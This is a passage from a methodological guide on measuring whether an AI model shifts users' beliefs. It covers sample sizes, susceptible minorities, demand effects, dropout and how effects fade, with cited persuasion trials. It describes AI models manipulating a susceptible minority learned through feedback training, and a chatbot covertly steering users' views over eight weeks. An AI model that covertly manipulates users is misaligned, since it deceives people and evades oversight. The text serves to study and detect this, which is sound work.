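All these calculations depend on a guess about the size of the effects. Most published effects come from models instructed to persuade, and they vary by more than a factor of ten. Velez and colleagues cite an average from the AI Trials Observatory, a continually updated review of randomized trials. Across nine trials, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. The other figures below come from their own experiments. The conversions assume the same 100-point scale and are rough, because the participants and questions differed.

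| What the AI did | Effect in standard deviations | Effect in points | People per group to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued against a conspiracy theory (nine trials) | 0.45 | 11 | 28 |
| Argued openly about basic income in one conversation | 0.36 | 9 | 44 |
| Gave a favourable view of social media when people had to discuss it | 0.17 | 4 | 200 |
| Argued covertly about basic income for eight weeks | 0.034 | 0.85 | 4,900 |

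*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found similarly large effects of open persuasion in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, models raised support for giving undocumented immigrants in-state college tuition by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. A developer who based a sample size on such results would recruit far too few people. An assistant that only picked up an incentive in training is more likely to have effects like those in the last two rows, and its effects could be even smaller.

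Differences between two versions of an assistant are smaller still, even when one version is much safer. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* found that warnings about AI cut the AI's persuasive effect by 48% across a set of experiments. In one of those experiments, the reduction was 1.8 points. A training objective that worked as well as the warnings might therefore produce a difference close to the smallest that four groups of 500 can detect.

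Running the two ordinarily trained assistants first is the cheapest way to find out. If their influence doesn't clearly reverse when the reward does, adding the path-specific groups at the same size would waste money.

### Influence on a small share of users

The average shift can be close to zero because the assistant influences almost nobody or because it strongly influences a few people. Experiments with simulated users have shown that training on feedback can teach a model to manipulate only a susceptible minority of users.

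Suppose an assistant moves 2% of its users by 20 points and has no effect on the rest. The average rises by 0.4 points, and detecting that takes about 22,000 people per group. In a study with 883 per group, about 18 people would have been manipulated, but the change in the average would be too small to distinguish from noise. If the assistant moved 5% of its users by 20 points, the average effect would still be 1 point, well within a 2-point margin.

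Researchers can look for this by comparing the spread of answers, or the share of people with very large shifts, between the assistant group and the placebo group. With normally distributed noise, these tests help only if the affected people move a long way:

| Test | People per group if 2% move by 20 points | People per group if 2% move by 40 points |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift | 22,000 | 5,500 |
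| Standard deviation of shifts | 27,000 | 2,200 |
| Share shifting by more than 40 points | 24,000 | 1,400 |

A 20-point shift is not much larger than the 15 points of ordinary noise, so no test can easily pick out the people who made one. A 40-point shift is rare without influence, so when some people shift that far, testing the share of very large shifts takes about a quarter as many people as testing the average. Real shifts aren't normally distributed, since many people give the same answer twice, so a developer should use data from an earlier placebo group to choose the threshold for a very large shift.

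The comparison has to be with a placebo group, not with the same people before the conversation. In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, the standard deviation of belief ratings rose from 15.6 before the standard conversation to 24.6 afterwards. Part of that rise was inevitable because Costello and colleagues had admitted only people whose ratings were in the upper half of the scale.

The average size of people's shifts, ignoring direction, is also misleading by itself. In *DeliberationBench*, individual answers about US policy changed by an average of 0.94 points out of 10 after a conversation about the topic. Noise alone would produce an average change of about 1.3 if the answers before and after had a standard deviation of 2.5 and a correlation of 0.8. The average is informative only when compared with the same average for people who discussed travel.

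### Recruiting likely targets

A study usually needs fewer participants if it recruits people whom the assistant is likely to influence. If a screening question raises the share of susceptible people from 2% to 10%, the average effect in the example rises from 0.4 to 2 points, and the study needs 883 people per group instead of 22,000. The result then applies only to the people recruited, so the developer has to estimate separately how common they are among users.

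Knowing whom to recruit is the hard part. One option is to recruit people who trust AI. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments with 2,594 people and found that each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale was associated with about 2 more points of belief change. Another option is to recruit people who initially disagree with the assistant. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, such participants shifted more in two of the three experimental conditions, while age and gender made no significant difference.

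A plausible predictor can still fail. Velez and colleagues replayed each participant's earlier conversations to predict how often the covert chatbot would find an opening to discuss basic income. The top third of participants by predicted openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but the effect on attitudes was no larger where the model predicted more openings. A developer with access to training data has a better starting point, because it can look for the kinds of users with whom the assistant's behaviour changed most during training.

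Researchers can also compare subgroups within an ordinary sample, but detecting a 2-point difference in effect between two halves of the sample requires about 3,500 participants per group, four times as many as detecting a 2-point average effect. With smaller samples and many possible subgroups, chance produces convincing patterns. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, the AI's effect was 8.3 points larger for women than for men (*p* = 0.003). Costello and colleagues then checked their first experiment and two earlier ones and found no such difference in any of them.

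The developer should therefore register a short list of subgroups, such as people with high trust in AI, before the study begins, and treat any other pattern as a hypothesis to test on new participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists subgroup analysis and the standard of evidence among the decisions that researchers should make explicitly when planning a study.

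### Several topics

An assistant may also influence people on some topics and not on others. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, the estimated effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on views about the minimum wage had a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. The pooled estimate for both issues and both directions of argument used data from more people, but its standard error was 5.1 points because the effects differed so much. The model moved people by 26 points when it argued for a policy and by 12 when it argued against one. Adding more issues would have made the pooled estimate more precise, but adding more participants would hardly have helped.

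With 500 people per group, a developer could assign 50 to each of ten topics. No single topic would have a precise estimate, but the developer would learn more about the assistant from the average than from 500 conversations about a single topic, such as meal plans. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes experiments on a much larger scale, in which 19 models were instructed to argue for one of 707 positions. If the topics are drawn from a larger set on which influence would have earned reward, the analysis should treat them as a sample, so that the margin of error includes the differences between topics.

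### Several training runs

If a study tests only one model per training objective, it can't separate the effect of the objective from chance differences between training runs. Adding participants makes the estimated difference between the models more precise, but doesn't show what caused it.

Suppose the influence of identically trained models varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point. In the four-group design, the standard error of the difference between objectives is then

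√(1/*k* + 225/*n*)

where *k* is the number of training runs per group and *n* is the number of participants per group, divided equally among the runs.

| Training runs per group | Participants per group | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 500 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 500 | 0.81 |

Three runs with 500 participants give a more precise estimate than one run with 2,000. With a single run, the standard error never falls below 1 point, however many people take part.

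The 1-point figure is invented. The differences that Chen and colleagues found between models can't be used to estimate the real one, because those models differ in much more than their random starting points. A study with one run per group can't estimate it either. A drop from 6 points to 0.5 would be hard to explain by chance variation of 1 point between runs, but the developer would have no evidence of how large that variation is. Three runs in each of the four groups, or twelve models, would give a rough estimate. The uncertainty in that estimate raises the smallest detectable difference between objectives from 1.9 points to about 2.8.

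The analysis has to account for how many models were tested, as well as how many people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports a donation experiment in which some human fundraisers were bound to be better than others. Its statistical model gave each persuader a separate random effect, so that a hundred conversations with one gifted fundraiser did not count as a hundred independent pieces of evidence about fundraisers. A developer can give each trained model a random effect for the same reason.

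Repeating the training on a second base model would test whether its effect depends on the model. Chen and colleagues gave several models the same one-sentence instruction to persuade with information. In their second experiment, GPT-5's effect fell from 20 percentage points to 11, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 17 to 20. The experiment changed the prompt, not the training, and Claude's rise was small compared with its standard error. But if the same instruction can nearly halve one model's influence and leave another's intact, a training objective that works on one base model may not work on another.

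## Demand effects, dropout and other confounds

A larger sample reduces chance error, but not errors that shift one group's answers more than another's. Participants may report a change of mind because they think the researchers want one. The people who resist an assistant most may drop out before the final question. Training meant to remove an incentive to manipulate may also change how long, friendly or accurate the assistant's answers are.

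### When guessing the purpose of a study biases the result

A *demand effect* is a change in answers caused by participants guessing what the researchers want. Suppose someone rates the two meal plans at 50, listens to an assistant praise plan A for ten minutes, and is then asked the same question again. They can easily guess that a higher rating is expected, and they may answer 55 to be helpful even though they would choose the same plan as before.

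The bias in a comparison follows from an equation that de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, set out:

measured difference = real difference + (demand effect in one group − demand effect in the other)

Random assignment does not remove demand effects, because participants can infer from the treatment what the researchers expect. In one example, a participant would give $4 out of $10 to a stranger whether or not the stranger knew about the choice. When the stranger knows, the participant guesses that the experimenter hopes for generosity and gives $5. When the stranger doesn't know, the participant guesses the opposite and gives nothing. The experimenter therefore measures an effect of $5, although the true effect is zero.

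If two assistants look equally persuasive, their demand effects are about the same and largely cancel. If one argues more openly, they don't. These invented figures show both cases, in points towards plan A:

| | Real shift | Demand effect | Measured shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally open: ordinary training | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Equally open: path-specific training | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Unequally open: ordinary training | 3 | 2 | 5 |
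| Unequally open: path-specific training | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The real difference between the assistants is 2 points in both cases, but the measured difference is 3.5 points in the unequal case. The unequal case is more likely in practice, because an assistant that gains nothing when people choose plan A will probably praise it less. Demand effects would then make the objective's effect look larger than it is.

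Reversing the reward doesn't remove the demand effect. An assistant that openly argues for A suggests to participants that the researchers want them to favour A, and one that argues for B suggests the opposite, so the demand effect reverses with the reward and adds to the measured shift in the rewarded direction. A placebo conversation about travel gives no hint about meal plans, so a comparison with it includes the whole demand effect.

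Some people also do the opposite of what they think researchers want. If an assistant shifts people's views by 3 points but they underreport the shift by 2 out of defiance, the study records a shift of 1, and a developer hoping to find no influence gets a false pass.

### Telling participants the hypothesis

One test for demand effects is to tell a random half of the participants what the researchers expect and see whether the treatment effect grows. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, did this in five surveys with more than 12,000 people, repeating five well-known experiments, including one on whether people prefer news from an outlet that favours their party. Some participants received a hint about the hypothesis, some read it in full, and some read either the hypothesis or its opposite, with a plausible reason. None of this information detectably strengthened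 the treatment effects. Mummolo and Peterson then offered some people 25 cents to answer in line with the hypothesis. The bonus changed the results of some experiments, but not the average across all five.

*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports the same pattern on the Prolific panel. Learning the hypothesis changed what people thought the study was about, but not their behaviour, judgements or attitudes.

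These results are less reassuring if the participants were barely reading. When told nothing about the hypothesis, 33% of the people in Mummolo and Peterson's surveys picked the right one from a list of six or seven. In the first survey, stating it outright raised that share by only 14 percentage points in one experiment and 19 in another, so many people could not recognise a hypothesis they had read minutes earlier. The blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) discusses this objection. People can't act on a hypothesis they haven't noticed, but someone who has just argued with an assistant for several minutes has probably noticed which side it was on, so demand effects could be larger after a conversation than after a short text.

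### Pushing answers in both directions

De Quidt and colleagues test for demand effects by pushing some participants to answer higher and others lower, then treating the two results as bounds on the answer people would have given without any demand. This works if people, on average, shift their answers in the direction they are pushed, and if the push is at least as strong as any hints the study already gives.

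"Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand" tested how much people change their behaviour when told what the researchers want. About 19,000 online participants did tasks such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger, with eleven tasks in all. In the weak version, participants read that the researchers expected people shown these instructions to do more, or less, than they normally would. In the strong version, they read that doing more, or less, would be a favour to the researchers. The average gap between the "more" and "less" groups was 0.13 standard deviations in the weak version and 0.6 in the strong one. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, that is about 3 and 15 points.

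Researchers bound a treatment effect by comparing treatment and placebo groups pushed in opposite directions. Suppose people who talked with an assistant average 57 when pushed down and 60 when pushed up, while the placebo group averages 54 and 56, respectively. The effect then lies between 57 − 56 = 1 point and 60 − 54 = 6 points, so demand cannot explain all of it. When de Quidt and colleagues bounded the effect of pay on effort this way, the lower bound stayed above zero even with the strong push.

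A developer could push each participant toward a higher or lower answer after the conversation, just before the final question, so that the push affects the answer but not the conversation. The wording can also be honest. De Quidt and colleagues told participants that they expected people "shown these instructions" to answer higher or lower, which was true because the instructions contained the push.

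Demand effects are a bigger risk for a study meant to show no shift than for one meant to show a large effect. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tested whether a dishonest experimenter could change a study's conclusion by strongly pushing the two groups in opposite directions. They tested four classic findings on 236 students and about 1,500 online participants. The pushes never eliminated or reversed an effect expected from earlier research. But where earlier research had found no difference, opposite pushes created a significant one in both online samples.

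The pushes that did this moved online answers by 0.08 to 0.15 standard deviations on average, or roughly 2 to 4 points on the same 100-point scale. That is at least as large as the 2-point margin in the meal-plan test, so a developer can't dismiss demand effects because they are usually small. But few studies would push people this hard by accident. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects*, a review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), concludes that the potential impact of demand effects is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with them.

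### A later survey that seems unrelated

Researchers can also ask the question again when participants no longer connect it with the experiment. In *Designing Information Provision Experiments*, Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart (2023) recommend good practice for dealing with demand effects, among other problems. One technique is the obfuscated follow-up. Some time after the experiment, the panel company sends participants an ordinary invitation to what looks like a new survey. This survey has its own consent form, asks for their age and education again, and puts several unrelated questions before the repeated one.

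If people who talked with the assistant still differ from the placebo group in the second survey, a wish to please the researchers is an unlikely explanation. If the difference has disappeared, the first survey may have measured only demand effects, or a real shift may have faded between surveys. A developer who hopes to find no shift should therefore not treat a null result in the second survey as proof of demand effects in the first.

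Researchers could randomly assign half of the participants to an open follow-up survey and the other half to a disguised one, after the same delay. Real shifts should have faded equally in both halves, so a larger effect in the open survey would suggest demand effects or a wish to appear consistent.

### Changing one feature of a conversation at a time

*Just the Facts* is the closest thing to a demand test in conversations with an AI. Costello and colleagues compared these versions of their conversation about conspiracy theories in two experiments with 2,193 Americans. The last column estimates how much of the standard conversation's effect each version kept, with a 95% credible interval:

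| Version | Average fall in belief (points) | Share of the standard effect kept |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 | |
| Participants told the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 | 84% (49 to 125) |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 | 106% (70 to 151) |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 | 105% (69 to 151) |
| AI told to be brief | 13.8 | 124% (88 to 173) |
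| Belief rated before participants set out their evidence | 10.3 | 93% (60 to 135) |
| Participants' evidence left out of the rated statement | 13.3 | 120% (87 to 165) |
| AI barred from using facts or reasoning | 3.8 | 35% (1 to 72) |
| **Second experiment** | | |
| Standard conversation | 14.6 | |
| One message, no conversation | 11.8 | 79% (58 to 101) |
| Unrelated conversation | 1.4 | |

In the first experiment, the effect clearly weakened only when facts and reasoning were barred. Changing the order of the questions or the wording of the rated statement made no detectable difference, so the fall in belief does not seem to be an artefact of how Costello and colleagues measured it. The unrelated conversation shows that little of the fall would have happened anyway.

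The intervals around these null results are wide enough that telling people about the AI's aim could have removed half of the effect, and rating belief earlier could have removed 40% of it. Costello and colleagues calculated afterwards that each of the six versions with no clear difference in the first experiment had at least a 97% probability of keeping half the effect or more. They acknowledge that half is a lenient standard. That experiment also had no placebo group, so the shares include about a point of change that would have occurred without any argument.

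If participants had lowered their ratings mainly to please the researchers, telling them the study's aim should have increased the effect. The estimated effect was slightly smaller instead, which is evidence against demand as the main cause. But the AI disagreed with everyone's theory from its first message, so participants who weren't told the aim could probably guess it, and disclosure may have added little. Disclosure can also make people resist, which could hide a stronger wish to please. The instructions that disclosed the attempt to persuade also described the AI as neutral and non-judgmental, so the message was mixed.

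The version without facts is arguably better evidence against demand effects. The AI still told people that their theory was false and tried to change their minds, so they could guess the aim just as easily, but their belief fell by only 3.8 points. If the wish to please is about equally strong in both versions, it can account for at most about a third of the standard effect. That assumption could fail if people feel able to give the expected answer only after the AI has offered a respectable reason for it.

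### Warning people about an AI's motives

Telling people about an AI's motives had a clearer effect in politics. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, in which a model usually argued against the participant's view. A randomly chosen group first read that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

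In the first experiment, participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and their answers included a choice between two charities. In the second, participants discussed one of fifteen political questions with Grok 4.5, and a third group received a more specific warning that included which way the model would argue. In this experiment, the general warning reduced attitude change by 3.2 points (*p* = 0.053) and the specific one by 3.5 points (*p* = 0.046), and the two did not differ significantly. Across both experiments, the warnings reduced attitude change by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Trust in AI did not fall significantly (an estimated 0.8 points out of 100).

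This result is compatible with the conspiracy study, where telling people the aim made no clear difference. A cut of 48% would leave 52% of the effect, which is just inside the interval of 49% to 125% that Costello and colleagues found.

Participants who wanted to please the researchers should have moved further once they knew which way the model would argue, but participants moved less. However, they could also infer from a warning about manipulation that the researchers wanted them to resist. Some may have been persuaded as much as the others but chosen not to report it, so the 48% may include a demand effect.

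The result also matters for the wording of the consent form, because a form that describes the assistant's advice as possibly one-sided resembles the warning. If the form halved a real shift of 3 points, the study would measure 1.5, which is within a 2-point margin, but ordinary users without the form would still shift by 3. Using the same form for every group keeps the groups comparable but doesn't correct the underestimate. If an ethics committee agrees, a developer could give a random half of the participants a more neutral form and check whether they shift more.

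### When people leave before the final question

If different kinds of people drop out of each group, random assignment no longer keeps the groups comparable. Suppose an assistant moves nine-tenths of its users 4 points towards plan A and irritates the rest, who move 6 points away. The average shift is 3 points, but if the irritated users close the window before the final question, the measured average is 4 points. Dropout can also make an assistant look safer than it is, if the people it affects most are the ones who leave.

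In the second experiment by Costello and colleagues, 5.1% of people left after starting the standard conversation, compared with 0.8% of those who read a single message and 2.4% of those who had the unrelated conversation. Differences this large would rarely occur by chance (*p* = 0.002). Eight of the 26 people who left had received no message from the AI because the software failed. Excluding these failures, the rates were still uneven, at 3.7%, 0.8% and 1.0%.

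Costello and colleagues checked how much dropout mattered by assuming that everyone who left kept their original belief. The effect of the standard conversation, relative to the unrelated one, fell from 13.2 points to 12.5. They call this assumption conservative, but people who left may have been annoyed enough to believe the theory more strongly.

The most cautious approach is to fill in the missing answers with the most extreme values possible. People in this experiment started at about 80 out of 100. The effect is smallest if the 18 people who left the standard conversation would all have risen to 100 and the 5 who left the unrelated one would all have fallen to 0. Swapping those assumptions makes it largest:

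| Assumption about the people who left | Effect of the standard conversation (points) |
|---|---|
| Same average change as those who stayed | 13.2 |
| No change | 12.5 |
| Most unfavourable to the effect | about 9.5 |
| Most favourable to the effect | about 17 |

The conclusion holds even in the worst case. The width of this range is the sum of the two dropout rates times the length of the scale, which here is 7.5% of 100 points, or 7.5 points.

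A range like that matters much more for a shift near zero than for a 13-point effect. If 2% of people leave each group and the remaining participants show no difference, the true effect could be anywhere from −2 to +2 points. Dropout alone would then take up a 2-point margin, before any allowance for chance. In the second warning experiment, 7.9% of the group with no warning dropped out, compared with 11.6% of the group given the more specific warning, so the range is 19.5 points wide around an estimate of 3.5. The first experiment lost about 1% of each group, so dropout could distort its result much less.

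Dropout can bias a comparison between assistants even when the rates are similar, because one assistant may drive away sceptics while another bores enthusiasts into quitting. A significance test on the rates can't detect this.

The extreme values are usually far too pessimistic, so a developer can set a more realistic limit in advance. If nobody who left would have moved more than 20 points in either direction, 2% dropout in each group adds only 0.8 points of uncertainty either way. Another method assumes that the assistant drives some people away but never keeps anyone who would have left the placebo conversation. Researchers then remove a share of the placebo group equal to the excess dropout, about 6 of the 203 people in the conspiracy study. They remove the people with the highest answers in one calculation and those with the lowest in another. Reducing the number of missing answers is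 better still, for example by paying people who left to come back and answer the main question.

### When training changes more than the incentive

Two assistants with different training will differ in more than their incentives. After path-specific training, an assistant might write shorter answers, sound less friendly, refuse to compare the meal plans, make more factual mistakes or bore users so that they type less. Any of these could change its influence on users.

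In the conspiracy experiments, instructions meant to change one feature of the model's writing also changed others. When told to be brief, the model wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made 18 factual claims instead of 26. Another language model also scored it 1.12 standard deviations lower on building rapport, but only 0.35 lower on using evidence. Telling the model to inform people rather than persuade them reduced its rapport score even more, by 1.42 standard deviations.

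If an assistant becomes less persuasive because it gives users fewer facts, the drop is especially easy to mistake for successful training. Barring the AI from using facts and reasoning cut its effect by about two-thirds. If path-specific training made an assistant vaguer, its influence might fall similarly, and users would lose useful facts and reasoning.

Refusals can also make it look as though training reduced steering when it didn't. Suppose the ordinary assistant moves people by 6 points, and path-specific training makes the assistant refuse to discuss the plans in 30% of conversations. The average then falls to 4.2 points, even if the assistant steers people just as much whenever it answers.

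A natural response is to adjust the results statistically for length, warmth or refusals, or to compare only conversations that match on them. This can create a difference that doesn't exist, because these features depend on the user as well as the assistant. Suppose curious people shift more than reserved people, and both assistants have exactly the same influence:

| Users | Number per group | Shift with either assistant | Ordinary assistant's replies | Path-specific assistant's replies |
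|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | 50 | 6 | long | long |
| Reserved | 50 | 2 | long | short |

The average shift is 4 points with both assistants. Among people who received long replies, the average is 4 points with the ordinary assistant and 6 with the path-specific one, because only curious people received long replies from the path-specific assistant. Matching on length therefore makes the path-specific assistant look more influential. Excluding refusals causes the same problem, since people whose questions trigger refusals probably differ from the rest.

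Adjusting for differences between conversations, such as warmth, can also remove part of the effect under study. If ordinary training taught an assistant to steer people by flattering them, anti-manipulation training might reduce steering by making the assistant less warm. Comparing only equally warm conversations would then hide that reduction.

Costello and colleagues analysed which features of the conversation accompanied larger falls in belief. Across four versions of the conversation, an increase of one standard deviation in the use of evidence was associated with a further fall of 4.9 points, while rapport made almost no difference. They used ratings of only the AI's first message, which avoids part of the problem because the participant had not yet replied to it. But that message still responded to what the participant had written about the theory, so differences between participants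 could have affected both the message and the change in belief.

The main result of a test should therefore be the unadjusted difference between the assistants, because users will get the whole assistant and not only its incentives. A developer can describe the side differences by sending both assistants the same fixed messages and comparing the replies for length, warmth, refusals and accuracy. Because the messages are fixed, participants' behaviour cannot affect this comparison.

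If the assistants' replies differ a lot in length, for instance, the developer can test whether length matters by randomly assigning another group of users to an ordinary assistant that has been told to write shorter replies. Suppose the ordinary assistant originally shifts users 6 points in the rewarded direction and the path-specific assistant shifts them 0.5. If the ordinary assistant still shifts users 6 points when its replies are as short as the path-specific assistant's, length explains little of the reduction. If the shift falls to 1 point, a word limit might have achieved most of what the objective did, although the developer would need to check what else the instruction changed.

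## Following people for weeks, and in ordinary use

In most of the studies so far, participants answered the final question within minutes of the conversation. Measuring that soon counts shifts that will be gone in a month and misses shifts that are too small to detect after one conversation but add up over many.

A simple model shows how much the missed shifts could matter. Suppose a daily conversation moves a user 0.3 points towards meal plan A, and half of any shift fades within a week. About 90.6% of a shift then survives until the next day, so with daily use the total levels off at

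0.3 / (1 − 0.906) ≈ 3.2 points.

An assistant like this would easily pass a single-conversation test with a 2-point margin, even though its regular users would end up shifted by well over 2 points. With one conversation a week, the total shift would level off at 0.6 points. These figures depend on every conversation adding the same amount, which is doubtful, since hearing an argument for the sixth time probably shifts someone little. Researchers therefore have to measure both how fast shifts fade and whether they accumulate.

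### How much of a shift remains

The largest studies of how persuasion fades have measured political attitudes. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had language models argue for policy positions with British adults, then contacted some of them again a month later. GPT-4o retained 36% of its immediate effect for conversations about ten chosen issues and 42% for conversations about a wider set.

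*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found a smaller lasting effect in a much later follow-up. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked people from their three attitude experiments for their views again. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), about 14% of its original size. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up.

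Shifts seem to fade quickly in the first weeks and slowly after that, although the two studies used different models and issues. A constant rate of fading doesn't fit these results, because if 40% of a shift survived each month, about 1% would be left after five months and almost nothing after ten.

In a pilot for their basic-income experiment, Velez and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that argued that social media is good for mental health or to one that gave a balanced account, then surveyed them six more times. The two groups' attitudes differed by 0.17 standard deviations while the instructions were active and by 0.10 three weeks later. The difference stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 from the fifth to the eighth week, then fell to 0.03 in the ninth, when it was no longer distinguishable from zero. The effect on one belief lasted longer than the average effect. After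 eight weeks, people who had used the favourable chatbot were still less inclined to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, and a little over half of the original difference remained.

Two studies of more personal outcomes found that the effects did not fade measurably. Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, randomly assigned 400 people to an unrelated conversation or to a dialogue about intellectual humility, the recognition that one's own beliefs may be wrong. The dialogue raised people's self-rated humility by 0.187 points on a seven-point scale, and the effect was the same 14 days later. But the 95% confidence interval for the decline runs from −0.092 to 0.091, so the effect could have shrunk by about half. The dialogue also taught people that humility is good, and two weeks later they may still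 have remembered how a humble person would answer the questionnaire.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for leniency about acts they had rated above the midpoint and for strictness about those they had rated below it. Among the 47 people who came back after about two weeks, ratings of the acts for which the chatbot had urged leniency fell from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation and were 6.81 at the follow-up. Ratings of comparison acts, which people had discussed with a neutral chatbot, also fell, to 0.03 points below their starting level straight after the conversation and 0.20 points below it at the follow-up. Subtracting that drift leaves an effect of 0.47 points both times, although Teng and colleagues describe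 the effect as growing stronger.

Because the first rating determined the direction of argument, regression to the mean could produce a similar pattern. The change would also appear to last in full, because the chance error in the first rating would be missing from both later ones. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out, but the sample is small.

Arranged by delay, the results look like this:

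| Outcome | Delay | Share of the immediate effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | 2 weeks | about 100% (roughly 50% to 150%) |
| Moral judgements, towards leniency | 2 weeks | about 100%, after subtracting the drift |
| Views on social media | 3 weeks | 58% |
| Policy attitudes | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Views on social media | 8 weeks | 35% |
| Views on social media | 9 weeks | 16%, not distinguishable from zero |
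| Policy attitudes | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

These studies don't establish that shifts in moral values and character traits last longer than shifts in political opinions. Both studies that found no fading stopped at two weeks, and every study that found fading measured it after a longer delay. If effects faded at the rate seen in the first three weeks of the social media pilot, about 70% of an effect would remain after two weeks, which is well within the range for the humility study. To compare how fast different outcomes fade, researchers would have to measure them after the same delay.

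Even a shift that fades can have lasting consequences if the person acts on it first. Someone who leaves a job on an assistant's advice may change their mind within a month, but they will already have left. For choices that people make straight away, the immediate effect is therefore what matters. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), a randomized trial with 2,302 people in the UK, 75% of those who had a 20-minute discussion with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships later reported following its advice.

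### Eight weeks of covert argument

In their main experiment, Velez and colleagues tested whether shifts accumulate when people use an assistant for their own purposes. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email and built them a chat service with web search, file upload and voice. Participants could choose between DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 and import their preferences from their usual chatbot. For the first four weeks, the researchers did not use the service to try to change anyone's view of basic income. Participants did paid tasks on it, such as planning a trip, and their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

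The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. In the covert group of 1,422, the chatbot could argue against the participant's view of basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. A control group of 1,106 used the unmodified chatbot. Another 632 used the unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey. Everyone received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

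The estimated effect of the covert argument was 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval from just below zero to 0.069), about a tenth of the 0.36 from the single open conversation. The researchers also asked one question about basic income in weekly surveys. None of the seven weekly estimates differed significantly from zero, and they showed no clear upward trend.

Part of the reason is that basic income seldom came up, even though the researchers had chosen it because it is relevant to so many everyday subjects. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had seen a mention. The researchers then added an economic news story to the daily digest and suggested economic and financial topics on the home page, in all groups. These changes nearly doubled that share, to 60%. Abortion came up in only 0.04% of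 conversations and immigration in 0.3%.

Some participants noticed the covert arguments. Compared with the control group, people in the covert group were 0.13 standard deviations more inclined to say the service was trying to persuade them, and 0.11 standard deviations less inclined to keep using it. They did not send detectably fewer messages during the study.

Velez and colleagues list some limitations that could have increased the effect and others that could have reduced it. Attitudes to basic income should be easy to change, because few people have firm views on it, and the payments and added features created more opportunities for persuasion than ordinary use would. However, the instruction was deliberately restrained, four weeks is a short time to get used to an assistant, and the consent form had warned participants that they might encounter persuasion. The researchers changed only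 the chatbot's instructions. Training a model to persuade can make it more persuasive than instructions alone, so the small effect is limited evidence about the effect of a model that acquired an incentive to persuade in training.

### Correcting for people who never heard the argument

The 0.034 is an average over everyone in the covert group, including those who never heard the argument. To estimate the effect on people who did, Velez and colleagues divided it by the difference in exposure between the groups:

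effect on those exposed = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

The 0.51 comes from people who answered the final survey. Assignment to the covert chatbot made them 51 percentage points more likely to have at least one conversation in which it argued the intended side. That is lower than the 60% who saw a mention of basic income, because some mentions didn't argue the intended side. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected effect is about 0 to 0.14.

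The correction depends on two assumptions. The first is that nobody would hear the argument from the ordinary chatbot but miss it with the covert one. This is safe here because fewer than 1% of people in the other groups heard it at all. The second, which is less certain, is that assignment to the covert chatbot can change attitudes only through at least one conversation that argues the intended side. If a hedged mention also changed people's attitudes, the correction attributes that change to the 51% and overstates the effect on them. The corrected figure averages people who heard the argument once with people who heard it many times, so it is not an effect per conversation.

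Correcting for exposure doubles the estimate, but it is still about a fifth of the 0.36 from the open conversation. The arguments were also shorter in the covert conversations, where the sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one.

Some of the remaining gap may be due to the effect fading, since people answered straight after the open conversation but might have heard the covert argument weeks earlier. Among the 24% of respondents who had a suitable opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, the corrected effect was 0.14, about two-fifths of the open conversation's. Velez and colleagues caution that this subgroup may differ from the other respondents in other ways, because participants' own behaviour determined who was in it.

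### How often the subject comes up

When researchers pay people to discuss a subject, they measure how much the assistant influences someone once the subject has come up. Its influence in ordinary use also depends on how often that happens:

average shift in use = share of users exposed × average shift among those exposed

In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues doubted that many people would choose to have long, demanding political conversations with an AI outside a survey.

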